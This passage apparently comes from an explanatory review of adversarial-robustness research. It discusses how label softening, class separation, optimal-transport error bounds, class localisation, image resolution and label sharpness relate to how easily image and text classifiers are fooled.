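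To measure this sharing, they use attacked test images to calculate how much each latent feature contributes to the score of the correct class. This gives each class a list of contributions. The cosine similarity between two classes' lists is high when the network relies on the same features for both.

In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, sharing increased until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, but had fallen substantially by epoch 200. Robust overfitting is worse at larger training budgets.

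Wei and colleagues suggest that ordinary labels cause a network to discard features that classes share. Suppose a network gives an automobile image a score of 5 for "automobile", of which 2 comes from the wheels. The wheels also give "truck" a score of 2, and the other eight classes score 0. The training loss is 0.099. If the network ignores the wheels and gets all 5 points from the car's roof, the "truck" score falls to 0 and the loss falls to 0.059. Training therefore pushes the network to ignore the wheels, although they help to distinguish an automobile from a cat when an attacker obscures the roof.

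Softer labels can reverse this preference. If the label gives "automobile" a probability of 95% and "truck" 5%, the loss is 0.25 with the wheels and 0.31 without them. Wei and colleagues tested labels from knowledge distillation, where another trained network provides the probabilities. With these labels, the amount of sharing differed little between the most robust point in training and the end. They cite earlier work in which such labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

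The timing does not prove that losing shared features causes robust overfitting, because the network also memorises training images during the same period. But the result is a reason to doubt that training should push all classes equally far apart, as the fixed-centre losses do. How labels are softened may also matter. AVmixup moves probability equally towards every class, whereas distillation can give more to classes that resemble the true one.

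## Whether measured properties of real datasets predict robustness

Most theorems about robustness assume something about the data distribution, such as how far apart its classes are or how much volume each class occupies. Researchers can estimate these properties from a sample of real images and compare the estimates with the robustness of trained networks.

### Distances between images of different classes

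*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such a distribution, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input withstands every attack smaller than r, for the same reason as in Richardson and Weiss's theorem on classes with matching spreads.

To test for this property, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the closest training image with a different label. The table compares the smallest of these distances in each dataset with a typical attack budget. It also gives the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained networks at that budget, under 10-step projected gradient descent.

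| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance divided by the budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 43.5% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 54.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 82.3% |

In all four datasets, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is larger than the perturbation budget. On MNIST it also exceeds 0.3, the budget in most experiments on that dataset. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes. The distances exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness on these datasets comes from current training methods and is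 not inherent.

However, separation does not predict which dataset is easier to defend. Relative to the budget, MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost equally well separated, but their robust accuracies differ by more than 54 points. SVHN is less than half as well separated as CIFAR-10, yet its robust accuracy is 11 points higher. Results from four datasets, each with a different network, are little evidence on their own, but Ding and colleagues also found large differences in robustness between versions of MNIST that have the same distances between classes.

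Even when classes are separated, training may not find the robust classifier, because picking the nearest class requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and a learner has only a sample. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack, about 50 percentage points above its result on test images. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap.

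This gap suggests that there were too few samples or that training chose a poor classifier among those that fit them. To narrow the gap, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout made almost no difference.

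### A separated sample can come from touching classes

The theorem concerns every input the distribution can produce, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that images close to another class must be rare, because none appeared among the test images.

That argument is risky in high dimensions. In the earlier cube example, where the labels depend on the sum of all 3,072 features, the two classes touch, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can fool the Bayes-optimal classifier on nearly every input. Yet in a random sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart, farther than in any of the four real datasets, because two inputs nearly always differ greatly in at least one feature, whatever their labels.

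Labels can also hide an overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, cite a relabelling project in which people gave uncertain labels to more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they saw. If an image could belong to either of two classes, no classifier can always be right about it, with or without an attacker. The standard dataset records only one label for each image, so measuring distances cannot reveal this overlap. But some of the uncertainty may come from careless labelling, which would not limit the best possible classifier.

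### Computing the lowest possible error under attack

Separation depends only on the closest pair of images from different classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses all the distances between two classes to calculate the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

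Suppose a dataset has four points on a line, with + inputs at 0 and 2 and − inputs at 1 and 5. The lowest possible error depends on how many separate pairs the attacker can merge:

| Budget ε | Pairs within 2ε | Most pairs without reusing a point | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0 and 1; 2 and 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0 and 1; 2 and 1; 2 and 5 | 2 | 50% |

At ε = 0.6, the − input at 1 is close to both + inputs, but a classifier that predicts + below 3.5 and − above it misclassifies only that input under attack. At ε = 1.5, the attacker can move the inputs at 0 and 1 to 0.5, and those at 2 and 5 to 3.5. Each pair has opposite labels, so any classifier makes at least one error per pair, and always giving the same answer is as good as any other strategy.

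When both classes have the same number of points, the lowest possible error is the largest number of pairs that share no points, divided by the total number of points. A theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves this error.

Optimal transport extends the idea to continuous distributions. It moves all the probability of one class onto the other so that as little as possible moves farther than 2ε. If C is the fraction that has to move farther than 2ε, the lowest possible error for two equally common classes is (1 − C)/2. In the example at ε = 0.6, half the probability has to move farther than 2ε, so C = 1/2 and the lowest possible error is 25%. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, this method gives the same minimum error as Dan and colleagues' adversarial signal-to-noise ratio.

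### What the calculation gives for images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, dresses and trainers from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 training images from each class, and also adversarially trained a network for each pair. On clean images, the networks were 99.9% accurate on the first two pairs and 97% accurate on cats and horses.

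Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lowest possible error was zero at almost every budget. It rose to 50% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey.

Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks always had a higher error than the calculated minimum, and the gap grew with the attack budget. Adversarial training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The calculation suggests instead that CIFAR-10 should be the easiest to defend, because it takes a much larger budget to force the error to 50% there than on the other two datasets.

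Part of that apparent advantage comes from image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784, so changing every value by the same amount produces a change with about twice the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10. The difference in size does not explain why training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10.

The minimum is exact for the 4,000 images but tends to be too low for the distribution they came from, because the calculation allows a classifier to fit those particular images even if it would fail on others. A positive minimum is therefore evidence that the distribution limits robustness, but a minimum of zero is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

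The discrepancy can be large on the cube. Two random inputs are typically 22.6 apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the minimum error computed from a sample of 4,000 would be zero at every budget up to about 10. But if two equally common classes fill the cube, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that every classifier has an error of at least 49% at a budget of 0.5.

### Do natural images occupy small regions?

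According to Pal and colleagues, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised in a very small volume. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this condition in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* and asked whether larger images are easier to attack.

They used three collections: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated images that the classifier must attribute to one of ten generators (ResynthDB). They shrank the same images to several resolutions to vary the number of input values without changing the subject matter.

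To estimate the volume of a class, they fitted a box around all its images. The sides of the box follow the principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary most, next most and so on. With n values per image, they define

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

so the typical side length is e^(−λ), on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For VegSeed, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The typical side length therefore fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two collections showed the same trend, so the classes appear to be strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution.

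This estimate depends heavily on artificial copies of the images. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than n images, and n is 27,648 for 96 × 96 colour images. VegSeed has 300 images per class and Food-30 has 500, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe the copies as a numerical device and do not claim that they represent the true distribution.

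The number of images also affects the trend, because the estimated box becomes too small as n approaches that number, which is about 30,000. For independent Gaussian data, this error would raise λ by about 0.4 between the lowest and highest resolutions, much less than the observed increase of 2.1 for VegSeed. The error could be larger here because the copies are not independent.

Localisation is also a poor guide to whether the classes are separate. For VegSeed at 96 × 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for the whole collection and 2.91 for the average class, so the sides of the box around a class were typically 55% as long as those of the box around the whole collection. For ResynthDB, the figure was 79%. Most of the localisation is therefore common to all the images, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test separation, which they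 consider generally intractable for real images.

### Are larger images easier to attack?

The second part of the study tested 192 networks across four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. An ℓ2 attack searched for the smallest change that fooled each network. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The last two columns give ℓ2 norms converted from the published mean squared changes.

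| Collection | Mean squared change per value, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.000003 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high input dimension is a fundamental factor in vulnerability, because larger images needed much smaller changes per value. But the larger images needed larger changes in total ℓ2 norm. Both measures are valid, since the change per value is closer to what a person would notice and most theorems limit the total.

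The study leaves open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. A simple argument suggests that the networks and their training are responsible. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 × 64. To change the averaged image by a given mean squared amount, an attacker must change the original by at least as much. The combined classifier would therefore be about as robust per value as the smaller network. Yet the best VegSeed network at 256 × 256 withstood a mean squared change of 0.000074, about a ninth of the figure at 64 × 64.

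The data at the higher resolution thus allow more robustness per value than training achieved, though perhaps with some loss of clean accuracy, which was typically lower at 64 × 64. The larger networks may have relied on fine details that improve accuracy but are easy for an attacker to alter.

Localisation did not predict robustness in these experiments. As resolution rose, the classes became more localised while robustness per value fell. At 64 × 64, ResynthDB had the most localised classes of the three collections and the least robust networks. This doesn't contradict Pal and colleagues' theorem, because localised classes can still overlap.

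### Label sharpness in medical and natural images

A more direct way to test a property is to measure it across many datasets and correlate it with robustness. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, did this for seven datasets of medical scans and four of ordinary images, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They trained six networks on each dataset, using two-class tasks with 500 to 1,750 training images.

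Their predictor, label sharpness, is the largest value of

|yⱼ − y_k| / ‖xⱼ − x_k‖₂

over all pairs in a sample of 1,000 images, where the labels y are 0 or 1. It equals 1 divided by the smallest ℓ2 distance between images with different labels, so it is the inverse of a separation measure. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical scans as for ordinary images. This makes sense, because a small tumour can change the label of a scan while leaving most of the picture the same.

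They measured robustness by how much an attack with a single gradient step raised the loss on test images. Across the six networks, the correlation between this increase and label sharpness ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 at a budget of 1/255, and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255. Label sharpness therefore accounts for 3% to 59% of the variation, depending on the network and budget. If each of the 11 datasets counts as one observation, only eight of the 24 correlations exceed the threshold of about 0.60 for significance at the 5% level.

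Konz and Mazurowski support the result with a theorem that the guaranteed average robustness scales as 1 divided by label sharpness when the training set is large enough. Their argument has a gap because they infer the network's sensitivity to small changes from how quickly labels vary between real images, and attacked images need not resemble real ones. A network's output can change slowly from one real image to another and still change abruptly in other directions.

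The correlations do not measure how well label sharpness would predict robustness on a new dataset. Konz and Mazurowski also examined a collection of skin photographs, which resemble both medical scans and ordinary images. The properties of this collection, and of networks trained on it, often fell between those of the two groups. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than predicting a robustness score in advance. They also measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images can vary, but used it to explain clean test loss. They did not measure feature variance or compare the spread of the classes.

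### Predicting the robustness of text classifiers

*A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data* (Dang, Le and Le, 2024) used 13 features of the training data to predict how robust text classifiers would be to attacks that alter the text. The classifiers were transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task. The aim was to estimate robustness before fine-tuning, without generating adversarial examples.

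Dang and colleagues report that properties of the training data correlate strongly with robustness. Models were more robust when the embeddings of their training texts, the lists of numbers that represent the texts, were packed more densely. They also report that their robustness predictor transfers between transformer models and is 30 to 193 times faster than ordinary robustness testing.

Transfer between models shows that the predictor works for a different network, but it may still fail on an unfamiliar dataset. With 13 inputs, a predictor can fit a small group of datasets partly by chance, so a stronger test uses datasets left out of the fitting.

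Low-variance data lie close together, so embedding density is related to variance. But density also rises with the number of texts, and overall density does not show whether the classes have equal variance. The result therefore does not test Richardson and Weiss's account of asymmetric classes.

### Why correlations do not identify the cause

Properties of real datasets tend to change together. Medical scans differ from ordinary photographs in label sharpness, texture, colour and the size of the details that determine the label. If any of the other differences makes medical scans easier to attack, label sharpness will still correlate with vulnerability across the two groups. Konz and Mazurowski raise a similar caution about their explanation for differences in clean test loss.

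Comparisons between large pretrained models have the same problem. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that ten times more training data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on much larger, less selective collections. These models also differed in architecture and training objective, so the comparison does not show which property of the selected images helped.

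Changing one dataset in a controlled way removes some of these differences but not all. Shrinking an image keeps its subject but removes fine detail and changes the attacker's options. Saturating it keeps the label but changes the variance of the pixels, the distances between classes and the effect of rounding. To isolate variance or class asymmetry, an experiment would have to vary that property while holding the distances between classes and the number of training samples fixed. Richardson and Weiss came close with their two versions of each face dataset, which was possible only because the images were artificial.
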